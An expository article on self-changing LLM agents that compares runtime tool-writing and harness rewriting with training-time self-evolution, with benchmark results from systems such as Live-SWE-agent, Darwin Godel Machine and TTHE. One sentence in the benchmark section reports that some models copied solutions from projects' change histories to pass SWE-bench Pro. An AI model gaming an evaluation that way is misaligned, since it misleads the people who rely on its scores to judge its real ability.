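# Runtime adaptation and training-time self-evolution in LLM agents

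## What an LLM agent is made of

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is an LLM run in a loop. The model chooses an action, a computer carries it out, the result goes back to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete. Such agents fix software bugs, query databases and operate other programs. Some also change themselves while in use, which is called runtime adaptation. For example, an agent may write itself a new tool halfway through a job, or keep notes that alter how it handles the next one. In training-time self-evolution, an automated search rewrites the agent's code, or further training changes its model, before the agent reaches users.

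### One bug, step by step

Suppose a user of a calendar library reports that events on 29 February vanish from the yearly view. A coding agent receives the report and a copy of the library's code. The model first writes a command to search the code for "year". The computer runs the command and returns a dozen matching lines. The model opens one of the files and finds a function that uses 365 days for every year. It writes a short script that reproduces the fault, edits the function, runs the script again and then runs the library's own tests. One test fails. The model uses the failure message to correct the edit, reruns the tests and submits the change. The full record of outputs, actions and results from the attempt is called a trajectory.

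The model keeps no memory of earlier steps, so at each step the surrounding program sends it the record so far, with the latest result added at the end.

That program can be very short. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds on the open-source mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code and lets the model act only through the command line. It keeps mini-SWE-agent's default limits of 250 steps and $3 per bug report. One of the paper's examples shows that details outside the model still matter a good deal. The standard command for replacing text, sed, returns a success code even when the text to be replaced does not occur in the file, so a model that relies on it may carry on as though the edit had worked. An editing tool that prints a warning in that case fixes the problem without changing the model.

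### Weights and harness

An agent has two parts, the weights and the harness. The weights are the numbers inside the model, usually billions of them. Training sets them, and they stay frozen unless someone trains the model further. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as everything wrapped around the model. Many papers call it the "scaffold". The model an agent runs on is its backbone, and the same harness can usually run on a different one.

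A harness has up to five kinds of content:

- Instructions, the text that the model receives before any task. They might tell it to reproduce a fault before touching the code.
- Memory, which holds notes from earlier tasks: that this library keeps its date functions in an unexpected folder, for instance.
- Tools, the programs that the agent can call.
- Skills, stored procedures in text or code that the agent can load and reuse on later tasks.
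- Control code, which runs the loop. It sends text to the model, executes the commands that come back and decides when to stop. It can also make the model try a task several times and pick the best attempt.

The starting agent in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a system that evolves coding agents, has two tools. One runs commands, and the other views and edits files, but only by showing or replacing a whole file. Each tool has a function that does the work and a short description of its name, purpose and inputs. The model is given the description and needs it to make a valid call. A tool can therefore fail because its function does the wrong thing or because its description leads the model to misuse it.

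A skill differs from a tool mostly in how long it is kept. In the system of Xia and colleagues, a tool is any script that the agent can run. One task involved library catalogue records in a format called MARC, some of them in binary files, and the agent wrote a script that printed them legibly. The script served that task only. Xia and colleagues propose that a later version of the system could save useful scripts as skills and load them when a similar task comes up. A script can become a skill without any change to its code, provided it remains available and the agent has some way of knowing when it applies.

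All of this is text and code, which is why self-change became practical so quickly. A model that can repair a calendar library can use the same abilities to edit its own instructions or rewrite its own editing tool.

### A notation for self-change

Chen and colleagues describe an agent as a policy, written π, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that turns situations into behaviour. Write x for a task and y for the trajectory that the agent produces. Then

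y ~ π_θ(· | x, c)

where θ stands for the weights and c for the harness. The sign "~" means that y is a random draw: models normally pick their words with some randomness, so the same agent can solve a bug on Monday and fail on it on Tuesday. A reward r records the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure.

An agent that changes itself must change θ, c or both. Adding the line "check leap years" to the calendar agent's instructions changes c, while training its model on a thousand date bugs changes θ. The two edits might have the same effect on the next bug report, but they differ in cost, in how easily a person can inspect them, and in whether they carry over to a new backbone model.

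The notation also covers the process of change. Let H(t) be the history up to task t, that is, every task so far with its trajectory and reward. In the general rule, a function f takes the current policy and the history and returns the next policy. If the weights stay frozen, the rule reduces to

c(t+1) = f(c(t), H(t)).

Chen and colleagues call f the evolver. It takes the current harness and the record of what happened, and returns the harness for the next task. Most current evolvers use only part of the record.

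An evolver can make only small changes. ReasoningBank, one of three methods that Chen and colleagues tested to see whether agents keep what they learned earlier, condenses finished attempts into short notes and retrieves the most similar note on later tasks. GEPA goes further and rewrites a section of the instructions. Meta-Harness gives a coding agent access to the instructions, memory, skills and control code, and accepts its edits only when they raise accuracy on a set of validation tasks. All three fit the equation, but they differ in how much of c the function f may change and in whether anything checks the new c before the agent uses it.

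Real systems depart from this notation in two ways. The counter t advances once per task, but the agent of Xia and colleagues writes tools during a task, so its harness changes between actions. The equation still works if t counts actions. The more serious problem is that the notation places f outside c, which is often not the case in practice. In *Darwin Godel Machine*, the agent edits its own code by running that code, so an improvement to c can also improve the next edit. Part of f is therefore inside the agent, but the rules for choosing which version of the agent to edit next remain outside, where the system cannot modify them.

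### How weights change

Changing θ requires training. The training software measures the error in the model's output as a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. This is repeated many thousands of times. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss measures how poorly the model predicts a text that someone has selected as a good example, such as the trajectory of a successful bug fix. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task without such an example, a check such as a test suite supplies the reward, and the update makes high-reward outputs more probable. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of reasoning in agents, describe a widely used variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to one prompt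 and compares each answer's reward with the group average. If passing the tests earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, two passes in eight attempts give an average of 0.25. The update makes the two successes more likely because they scored 0.75 above the average, and the six failures less likely because they scored 0.25 below it. These methods are poorly suited to an agent that should learn from every session. Chen and colleagues note that retraining after each session would be prohibitively expensive, and that fine-tuning on a handful of recent interactions tends to erode a model's general abilities.

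### The coding benchmarks

Much of the research on self-changing agents uses programming tasks, because a test suite can check the answers without a human. These task sets build on SWE-bench, whose website lists 2,294 tasks in the original set, all taken from real reports on the code-hosting site GitHub about 12 Python projects. *SERA* (2026) explains that the agent receives a report and must produce a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The task counts as solved if tests that failed before the patch now pass and no test that passed before now fails. The agent does not see the tests used for scoring.

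Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were impossible, or had tests that required things the issue report never mentioned. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a cleaned subset. According to *RealSWE* (2026), 93 professional developers reviewed a random sample of 1,699 tasks and kept 500.

SWE-bench Pro is harder. According to *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), its 1,865 problems may take a professional hours or days and often involve changes to several files. Only the 731 problems from 11 open repositories are public. The makers hold back a second set and draw a third from the private code of start-up companies. SWE-bench Multilingual applies the original SWE-bench method to languages other than Python.

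The Polyglot benchmark consists of exercises in which the agent writes a solution from scratch, usually in one file, so it has little need to navigate a large project. Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding assistant Aider, uses the benchmark mainly to evaluate Aider. The public leaderboard lets an agent see the test results once and try again. *Darwin Godel Machine* allows no second try, so its scores are not directly comparable to the leaderboard's.

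| Benchmark | Tasks | Source | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12 repositories | Python |
| SWE-bench Pro (public part) | 731 | 11 repositories | Python, Go, JavaScript, TypeScript |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 42 repositories | C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby, Rust |
| Polyglot | 225 | Programming exercises | C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python, Rust |

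OpenAI no longer recommends the two most prominent of these, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warned that Verified was increasingly contaminated, meaning that tasks and solutions had entered models' training data. OpenAI also audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about one task in six across the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. It recommended Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too, and now estimates that roughly 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

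Benchmark flaws do some harm to research on self-change, but less than they might seem to. Most of the experiments compare two harnesses on the same backbone model, so a broken task handicaps both. Contamination is a bigger problem because a model that has memorised a solution may pass with any harness, which hides any difference the harness makes.

### Sixty tasks at a time

Researchers often test agents on a sample of benchmark tasks to save money. *Darwin Godel Machine* estimates that running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet costs about $350, and an evolutionary search must test dozens of agents. The system therefore tests each new agent on 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code, then tests those that pass on 50 more. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), a later system of the same type, combined the two sets into a fixed 60-task benchmark, which other groups adopted.

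The sample from SWE-bench Verified covers only two of the benchmark's 12 projects. The first 10 tasks all come from Django, a framework for building websites. The other 50, as *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) also reports, are 25 from Django and 25 from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT choose 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and another 60 from Multilingual. The Pro tasks cover all 11 public repositories, but 15 come from one, the email program Tutanota. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* also uses 60 Pro tasks, and scores from the two papers are comparable only as far as their task lists match.

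The published list of 60 tasks in the Polyglot sample names the Python exercise "dominoes" twice, so there are only 59 different tasks. The score Liu and colleagues report for their starting agent supports this count, since 50.8% matches 30 tasks out of 59 but no whole number of tasks out of 60.

Each task in the 60-task Verified sample is worth 1.7 percentage points. Liu and colleagues report 78.3% for their own system and 73.3% for the Huxley-Gödel method, a difference of three tasks (47 against 44). Chance alone can move scores by that much. For an agent with a true success rate p, the standard error on n tasks is √(p(1−p)/n), which for p = 0.75 gives 5.6 points on 60 tasks and 1.9 on the full 500. Using the same 60 tasks for both agents removes the noise from drawing an easy or hard sample, but not the randomness in the models' own outputs, which a single run per task cannot average away.

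## What separates runtime adaptation from training-time self-evolution

Researchers use SWE-bench tasks in two ways. Xia and colleagues give them to a finished agent, as a user would, and the agent writes its tools while it works on the bug. Liu and colleagues use them before deployment. Their Mendel Gödel Machine runs rewritten versions of an agent on the tasks and uses the results to help choose which version to deploy. Neither system changes the model's weights. The systems differ in whether the agent changes before or after deployment, which is when it starts doing work that somebody wants done for its own sake.

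Runtime adaptation covers the changes an agent makes to itself after deployment, during or between tasks. Training-time self-evolution covers the changes that a search or training run makes in a separate phase before deployment, which developers then fix into the agent they deploy. If an agent consists of weights θ and harness c, training-time self-evolution chooses the starting pair (θ₀, c₀) that every deployed copy receives, and runtime adaptation is a rule that moves a copy away from that pair as it works. An agent can have both. An agent without such a rule is static once deployed, even if an elaborate search produced it.

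### Where the clock starts

Published papers apply these terms much less neatly. Liu and colleagues call their system a training-time method, though they acknowledge that its training signal involves no gradients. They use the term because the edits persist. The system scores each edited program on many tasks and stores it in an archive, and later agents inherit it. Xia and colleagues use "training" in the same sense when they describe the Darwin Gödel Machine as "offline training", since it also leaves the weights unchanged.

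Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Evolve*, use "training-time self-evolution" only for models that generate their own training data and learning signals. In STaR, for example, a model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems and then trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Updates after the model's training count as test-time, which puts the Darwin Gödel Machine in the opposite category from the one Xia and colleagues gave it. This definition of test time is broad enough to include work that most developers would do before release. The method that Chen, Xu and colleagues propose, for example, rewrites a model's instructions after looking at the correct answers to a batch of problems and scores each rewrite on a fixed holdout set.

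In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) distinguish intra-test-time evolution, which happens while the agent works on a task, from inter-test-time evolution, which happens between tasks. The inter-test-time category is very wide, covering an agent that learns from its previous work for a user, but also STaR and several reinforcement learning methods that they describe as exploiting the pre-deployment phase. A table in the survey lists STaR's updates as "pre-test time" and the Darwin Gödel Machine's as "test-time".

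Two application papers add to the confusion by using "test-time" more broadly. In *KPHarness* (2026), a paper on game-playing agents, "test-time harness evolution" begins when the underlying model's training ends and may run over many episodes. In *Breaking Babel* (2026), a paper on subtitle translation, a "test-time training loop" rewrites prompts and routing rules on the first 30% of each series, then freezes them. The loop trains no weights and does not run on the test material. The system's translation memory keeps updating through the remaining 70%. By the definitions used here, the prompts evolve at training time and the memory adapts at runtime.

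Most of this disagreement comes from different definitions of when runtime begins. For Chen, Xu and colleagues it begins when the model's training ends, for Gao and colleagues it begins anew with each task, and for Liu and colleagues it begins when the agent is deployed. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes a trained model and rewrites its harness before release, so it counts as runtime adaptation under Chen, Xu and colleagues' definition and as training-time self-evolution under Liu and colleagues'.

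"Without retraining" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that nobody changed the weights, or that nobody ran a preparatory phase before the first real task. Xia and colleagues' agent fits both meanings. The Mendel Gödel Machine fits only the first, because one of its runs on SWE-bench Verified took about 96 hours on eight H100 GPUs before it produced an agent to deploy. An agent that trains its weights during a task doesn't fit the first meaning, but it can fit the second if it skips the preparatory phase.

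### Four questions to ask of an edit

Four questions distinguish these methods better than the single contrast between runtime and training time: when the edit happens, what it changes, how long it lasts and who receives it, and what evidence is needed to accept it.

Self-evolution methods also differ in how they schedule updates. Some revise the agent after every task, some pool several trajectories first, and others go over the same tasks repeatedly. Because the methods share no natural unit, *SEAGym* (2026), a test environment for self-evolving agents, treats the update schedule as an experimental variable. Unless an experiment controls for the schedule, a gain that seems to come from a better update rule may come from more frequent updates or more varied evidence.

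In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) sort 108 methods by what each mainly changes. They count 51 that change assets (memory, skills, tools and context), 43 that change the architecture around them, such as the control code, and 14 that change model parameters. Edits to the program under repair do not count, because fixing a leap-year bug in a calendar library, for example, improves the library rather than the agent.

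The type of target also affects how easy an edit is to undo. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that text edits are reversible, whereas changes to the weights can't be rolled back precisely. That seems right for removing one lesson among many. Restoring a saved copy of all the weights is easy, but it also discards everything the model learned after that copy was saved.

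The definitions disagree most about how long a change must persist. Lin and colleagues require it to outlast the session. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of LLM agents in finance, likewise excludes reflection within a single decision episode. Zhou and colleagues accept reuse within one task, so a tool that the agent writes at step 20 and runs at step 30 can qualify if it helps. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, are stricter than all of them, requiring that later runs load the revision and that the mechanism for making revisions also survive. Under their definition, an evolved program that developers export and freeze is no longer a self-evolving agent after release, even if self-evolution produced almost all of its code.

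Whether an edit saves work overall can also depend on how long it lasts. Wei and colleagues describe a plugin that lets the coding agent Codex write tools during a task and keep them. They tested it on a simulated office workload in which spreadsheets from different regions needed similar calculations. On the first task, the agent's tool calls fell from 13 to 3, but it used 15.7% more tokens and took 54.9% longer. In a separate tally, the agent was ahead overall by the second task, and after five tasks it had saved 110,351 tokens and about 23 seconds. The two sets of figures disagree somewhat about the first task's overhead, so they are better read as an illustration than as a measurement. Still, an agent that discarded its tools after each task would incur that overhead every time.

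The same edit can affect more agents without changing. A tool may serve only the agent that wrote it, every agent that shares a skill library, or every copy of a product.

The evidence for an update therefore matters. Of the 108 methods that Zhou and colleagues examined, 99 learn from execution outcomes such as test results, 43 from a model's judgements and only 5 from human judgements. A passing test is much stronger evidence for the patch that passed it than for a general debugging rule that the agent derives from the patch. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction between evidence that an update was useful and permission to reuse it more broadly. Researchers do not agree on who should give that permission. Lin and colleagues exclude systems in which a person must approve each step, while Wei and colleagues allow human approval.

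Wei and colleagues also derive what a strict statistical gate would demand. Suppose a system compares each candidate harness with the current one on m fresh tasks. Let Δ be the true change in the failure rate and Δ̂ the measured change. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, all of N such comparisons satisfy

Δ ≤ Δ̂ + √(2 ln(N/δ)/m).

The gate admits a candidate only if the right-hand side is negative. With one candidate, 60 tasks and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.32, so the candidate must beat the current harness by more than 32 percentage points. With 24 candidates, the number of self-modifications in the 96-hour run above, the threshold is 45 points. Even with 500 tasks, the thresholds are 11 and 16 points, while that run raised its agent's score by 10 points. Because the bound allows for the worst case, a sharper test could admit smaller gains. The bound also assumes fresh tasks for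 every round of candidates, which few searches could supply.

### Five hard cases

The first case is a tool that disappears when the task ends, as with the agent of Xia and colleagues. Their proposal to save useful tools as skills is another case. The Mendel Gödel Machine is an example of an agent whose code evolved on a benchmark.

In *TTHE* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent rewrites its harness while it works through batches of test tasks, without access to the correct answers. Test-Time Self-Improvement, a method Gao and colleagues describe, trains the agent's weights instead. When the agent is unsure about a task, it writes itself one practice example, makes a small temporary update to its weights, and resets them afterwards.

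| Case | When the edit happens | What changes | How long it lasts, and for whom | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a tool and discards it | During a task | Tools | Until the task ends; this agent | The agent's own judgement | Runtime |
| Saves the tool | During a task, with saving at the end | Skills | Later tasks; any agent that loads the skill | No fixed test | Runtime |
| Has code evolved on a benchmark | Before deployment | Instructions, tools, control code | Until the next release; every copy | Benchmark scores | Training-time |
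| Rewrites its harness on unlabelled tasks | During each batch | Harness code, including prompts | Into the next batch; this agent | Traces, partial checks and a model's verdict | Runtime |
| Trains its weights and resets them | During a task | Weights | Until the reset; this agent | The agent's own uncertainty triggers it | Runtime |

The discarded tool is a script and the temporary weight update is gradient training, but their rows are nearly identical because both serve a single task and are then discarded. The temporary update also fits poorly with Gao and colleagues' definition, which requires a persistent effect, although they say they apply no rigid threshold. Other weight training at test time does have persistent effects. For example, the survey also covers models that change their weights by writing "self-edits", which are instructions for their own fine-tuning.

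If an agent writes a script that misreads some library records, the fault normally ends with the task. Saving the script takes only one extra command, but the fault can then return whenever a similar task comes up. The saved script is runtime adaptation for the agent that wrote it, but if the developers include it in the next release, it is part of the starting harness c₀ for the new copies.

Rewriting the harness on unlabelled tasks is the hardest case to classify. For each batch, the system of Nie and colleagues develops several versions of the harness, and a judge running on the same frozen model picks one. That version's stored outputs become the answers for the batch, and the next batch starts from the same version. This is runtime adaptation if someone wants the answers. If a developer ran the same loop on a sample batch and shipped the chosen version, it would be training-time self-evolution,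 even if the code were identical. The timing also affects what the score means, because Nie and colleagues grade a harness that has already adapted to the batch. The score therefore does not show how well the agent would do when it first encountered those tasks. The evidence is also weaker than on a benchmark with answers, because a database query can run without errors and still answer the wrong question.

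### Reasoning and policy learning

Liu and colleagues compare runtime adaptation to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and their own method to the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. Chain-of-thought uses more computation on one response, while GRPO changes the policy so that future responses improve.

The analogy fits well in how many tasks benefit and when resources are used. A tool discarded after one task helps only with that task and adds to the resources it needs, whereas an evolved harness needs many resources up front and then serves every later task. The policy half of the analogy is almost literal. The policy π_θ(· | x, c) depends on c as well as θ, so a lasting change to the harness gives future tasks a different policy without a gradient update.

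*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing whether runtime adaptation is another way to use computation on an answer. It gave each method a budget of five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. With no access to the tasks' tests, the starting agent solved 68.2% on average across three models. Making five independent attempts and letting the model choose one raised this to 72.3%, while revising the harness separately for each task gave 71.8%. On these tasks, changing the harness helped about as much as trying again, as we would expect if runtime adaptation were another way to use computation.

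Long games gave a very different result. ARC-AGI-3 puts the agent in unfamiliar games whose rules it must discover, and scores its efficiency against a human baseline. With Claude Opus 4.8 and a budget of 2,000 actions, an agent with a fixed harness scored 43.3. It scored 59.3 when it could revise its memory during the game, and 77.5 when it could also revise its skills, tools and other parts of the harness. One tool the agents wrote compares successive frames. An agent can then run it on every later move and get an exact comparison without working it out again. Longer reasoning has no real counterpart to this, so the analogy understates the value of runtime tools when a task is long enough to reuse them.

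Policy learning should help with tasks that the learner has not seen. Wang and colleagues tested this by splitting Terminal-Bench into 45 training tasks, 10 validation tasks and 34 test tasks. After they evolved a harness on the training tasks, the average test score stayed at 63.2%. Each test task is worth about three points, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain, and it covered only one evolution method. Liu and colleagues, however, report gains on unseen benchmarks and with other backbones. The flat result still exposes a weakness in the analogy, because later agents can inherit a change that does not help them.

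GRPO computes many small weight changes from rewards, while program evolution makes a few large edits, each of which depends on a model reading a record of past attempts and working out what went wrong. Chen, Xu and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning has dedicated algorithms for assigning credit and for balancing exploration against exploitation, while a model that rewrites its own context must do both by reasoning in language. A wrong diagnosis can therefore produce valid code that fixes the wrong problem. An archive limits the damage because it keeps the parent version available.

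Policy learning can also continue after deployment. LADDER, another method in the survey by Gao and colleagues, generates variants of a hard problem when it encounters one and runs reinforcement learning on them before answering. In *Learning to Self-Evolve*, Chen, Xu and colleagues first use reinforcement learning to train a model to write better revisions of its instructions, which it then does at test time. The reward is the resulting change in accuracy, so it is 0.3 for a revision that raises accuracy from 30% to 60% and −0.1 for one that lowers it from 80% to 70%.

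## How an agent changes itself during a task

Live-SWE-agent, a system by Xia and colleagues, prompts a model to write its own tools. It keeps the control code of mini-SWE-agent and adds only a passage to the opening instructions and a short reminder after each result.

### Permission and a reminder

The opening instructions recommend much the same steps as in the calendar example and require exactly one command per reply. Most of this text comes from mini-SWE-agent. Xia and colleagues add that the model can write tools in Python, that each tool should print informative output, and that a tool need not be useful beyond the current task. They include an example of how to create and run a script. They also instruct the model to make at least a simple editing tool.

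The agent writes a tool's script to a file with one command and runs it with another, so it doesn't have to register the tool with the harness. If the tool is faulty, the agent can edit the script like any other file.

After every command, the harness returns the output with a prompt for the model to review its work and decide whether a new tool would help. If the output reaches 10,000 characters, the harness instead returns a warning and suggestions for producing less text, such as writing a tool that shows only selected lines.

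Most of the resulting tools edit, view or search files. One search tool skips irrelevant folders, shows the lines around each match and stops after 20 matches. A long shell command could do much the same, but the model would have to get every option right each time. Another tool finds definitions, references and imports in Go code. With it, the agent solved a SWE-bench Pro task that the best earlier system had failed.

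The script for MARC catalogue records is a better example of a tool that would have been hard to plan in advance. It imports the MARC parser from the project under repair, loads a record and prints the language fields, or "NOT FOUND" if the parser returns no languages. This let the agent see which languages the project's own code extracted from each test record. The script depends on one file format, one project's parser and the fields relevant to one bug, so a developer would be unlikely to build it into a general coding agent, and the agent had little reason to write it before looking at the project.

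Xia and colleagues give this as a reason not to create all the tools at the start, and they also argue that a large set of tools can mislead a model. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) offers some support for the second claim, though from a single tool. Its harness-evolution loop almost never wrote tools, so the researchers installed one themselves, a detector for duplicated code. On C++ tasks with the model Haiku, evolution without the detector raised the success rate from 11.1% to 22.2%. With the detector, the rate ended at 9.3%, apparently because the loop spent its rounds integrating the tool instead of improving the agent's working rules.

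### The results of late 2025

Xia and colleagues tested the two additions on 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

| Version | Tasks solved | Tools per task |
|---|---|---|
| No tool-making (mini-SWE-agent) | 31 of 50 (62%) | 0 |
| Opening instructions, no reminder | 32 of 50 (64%) | 2.92 |
| Opening instructions and reminder | 38 of 50 (76%) | 3.28 |

With the opening instructions, the model made almost three tools per task but solved only one more task. Adding the reminder led to about one more tool for every three tasks and six more solved tasks. Xia and colleagues think the reminder leads the model to design tools for the specific bug. They may be right, but regular prompts to review the work might help even if the model wrote no tools. Testing a fourth version, with reflection but no tool-making, could have separated the two explanations.

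The sample is also small. If the full version solved ten tasks that mini-SWE-agent missed and missed three that mini-SWE-agent solved, it would have a net gain of seven, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time. On all 500 tasks, the same model's score rose from 70.6% to 75.4%, a gain of 4.8 points compared with 14 on the smaller sample. The larger test gives a better estimate of the effect, although Xia and colleagues reused published baseline results where they could.

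The effect also depended on the backbone. These results come from the same 50 tasks:

| Backbone | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Change in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 44% | 14% | −15 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 60% | 58% | −1 |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 68% | +4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 58% | 64% | +3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62% | 76% | +7 |

GPT-5-Nano's loss is far too large to be due to chance. Xia and colleagues read its trajectories and found that it failed to understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. GPT-5-Mini's small loss means little, since it gained 3.2 points on the full benchmark.

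Weak models may be unable to make their own tools, but they can still benefit from tools that someone else has made. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) gave models of different sizes tools for finding the relevant parts of a codebase. Accuracy rose from 11.4% to 21.4% for a model with 4 billion parameters, but only from 28.9% to 31.4% for one with 32 billion.

Stronger models also make fewer mistakes in their tools. In *El Agente Forjador* (2026), a system that builds agents for quantum simulations, Claude Opus 4.6 edited existing tools in 6.0% of its problem-solving iterations and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1.2%. Weaker models had to patch their tools more often during the run.

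### Replications with newer models

Live-SWE-agent's advantage mostly disappeared when other researchers tested it. *SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with plain mini-SWE-agent on five newer models, using 436 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 107 from the Python projects in SWE-bench Pro.

| Backbone | Verified: mini-SWE-agent | Verified: Live-SWE-agent | Pro: mini-SWE-agent | Pro: Live-SWE-agent |
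|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 72.5% | 55.1% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.4% | 67.4% | 44.9% | 40.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.6% | 74.3% | 45.8% | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.2% | 72.2% | 57.9% | 52.3% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 75.5% | 72.7% | 48.6% | 55.1% |
| Average | 73.7% | 71.8% | 50.5% | 51.4% |

Live-SWE-agent solved more Pro tasks than mini-SWE-agent with some models and fewer with others, but the difference was never more than seven tasks. In total across all five models, it solved five more Pro tasks and about 41 fewer Verified tasks. Guo and colleagues used both as baselines for their own agent, so they had no obvious reason to favour either.

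*SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) also found little difference, even though Zhang is one of the developers of Live-SWE-agent. Ding and Zhang let each agent attempt every Verified task ten times and then selected one patch per task. Live-SWE-agent led by 0.2 points with Gemini 3 Pro and by 1.0 with the smaller Devstral-Small-2. Repeated attempts may hide an advantage that shows up in a single attempt. But Live-SWE-agent's score with Gemini 3 Pro was 75.6%, below the 77.4% that Xia and colleagues had reported for one attempt with the same model. Differences between experiments can evidently be large compared with the original gains of three to five points.

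One possible explanation is that newer models write tools without a reminder. In *CUAWright*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models a minimal harness for operating a computer through terminal commands alone. GPT-5.6 Sol saved at least one script in 89 of 105 desktop tasks. It created 776 executable files and ran 192 of them more than once. In one task, to find medical records from 2024 among the files on a desktop, it wrote a script that combined all the images into one picture so that it could inspect them together.

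mini-SWE-agent gives its model the same freedom to write scripts. If current models already use that freedom, the 2026 comparisons measure the value of the extra prompting, and tool-making itself could still matter a good deal. Lu and colleagues tried something closer to removing it. They told GPT-5.6 Sol not to change files directly through commands, and the share of tasks it fully completed fell from 27.6% to 15.5%. Unfortunately for this question, the ban also stopped the agent from keeping notes and editing documents directly, so tools account for an unknown part of the drop.

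### Rewriting the harness on a batch of tasks

Live-SWE-agent adds scripts but keeps its instructions and control code. TTHE, the system of Nie and colleagues, can rewrite both. On BIRD, a benchmark of questions about databases, it works through ten questions at a time:

1. The current harness attempts all ten questions, and the system saves the full traces.
2. Three copies of the harness become separate branches. A coding agent for each branch reads the code and traces from all three and edits its own copy. The three agents have different briefs: one makes conservative repairs, one explores and one takes an adversarial approach.
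3. Each edited harness attempts the ten questions again. If an edit produces code that won't load, the branch keeps its previous version.
4. After three rounds of editing, a judge chooses one of the three branches.

One frozen model fills every role, including the judge. The judge has no correct answers to consult, so it relies on three kinds of partial evidence. Execution health is whether an output runs and has a suitable form, such as a single number for a counting question. For round-trip consistency, the system reconstructs the question from the output and compares it with the original. The third kind, available only when a task comes with public tests, is how many of them the output passes. Nie and colleagues give the judge these signals along with the code and traces, rather than combining them into a score, and the judge can run further checks.

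The evolved BIRD harness looks up how the database spells a value before it writes a query. This guards against mistakes such as counting the schools in Fresno County by searching for "Fresno" when the database stores the name as "FRESNO". That query would run without errors and return zero. The harness also works out how many columns the answer should have, and it makes up to six attempts, with a specific error message after each failure.

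On SWE-bench, the coding agents found that the model sometimes issued no commands and submitted an empty patch. Telling it that an earlier attempt had failed seemed to make this worse. The new harness did not mention the failure and supplied a few starter commands.

With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the backbone, TTHE beat its starting harness on all six benchmarks in each of three runs. The average rose from 12.7% to 48.7% on BIRD and from 55.1% to 67.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On claw-eval, a set of office tasks across services such as email and a helpdesk, the average graded score rose from 48.9 to 69.4 out of 100.

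TTHE's gain on BIRD does not show how it would perform on an ordinary mix of questions, because Nie and colleagues built the 50-question set from ones that the starting harness repeatedly got wrong. They also compared TTHE with ten runs of the starting harness followed by a vote on the answer. In a single-run comparison, voting raised accuracy from 12% to 16%, while TTHE reached 50%. But voting selects the most common answer, which is likely to be wrong on questions that the harness repeatedly misses. The comparison therefore understates what extra attempts can achieve on other tasks, such as those in Wang and colleagues' Terminal-Bench experiment.

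A test on unfamiliar databases is more persuasive. Nie and colleagues evolved a harness on 30 questions from three databases, froze it, and applied it to 20 questions from four others. It answered 10 correctly, compared with 2 for the starting harness. When they let TTHE continue adapting on the new questions, the total rose to 13. The new questions came from the same difficult set, but the frozen harness's improvement on new databases shows that at least some of its changes were general.

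### Redirecting an agent while it works

A long task can go wrong well before there is a result to learn from. *PILOT in the Loop* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes PILOT, which addresses this by dividing the work between a supervisor and one or more workers. All run on the same frozen model, but each has a separate record of the conversation. While a worker's record fills up with commands, output and dead ends, the supervisor's stays short, which should help it notice that the whole approach is failing.

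A worker can report progress and carry on, or ask a question and wait for a reply. The supervisor can read parts of the worker's trajectory and send guidance for its next turn. It can also stop the worker and start another.

One task was to write a program for CoreWars, a game in which small programs fight inside a simulated computer. The worker spent more than 20 minutes adjusting a design that kept drawing its matches. The supervisor told it to find a published program and test it against the five actual opponents, and the result passed every threshold. In another task, the supervisor caught a coding error. The worker had split a neural-network layer across several processes and added a constant, the bias, in each one, so with four processes the sum would have included the bias four times.

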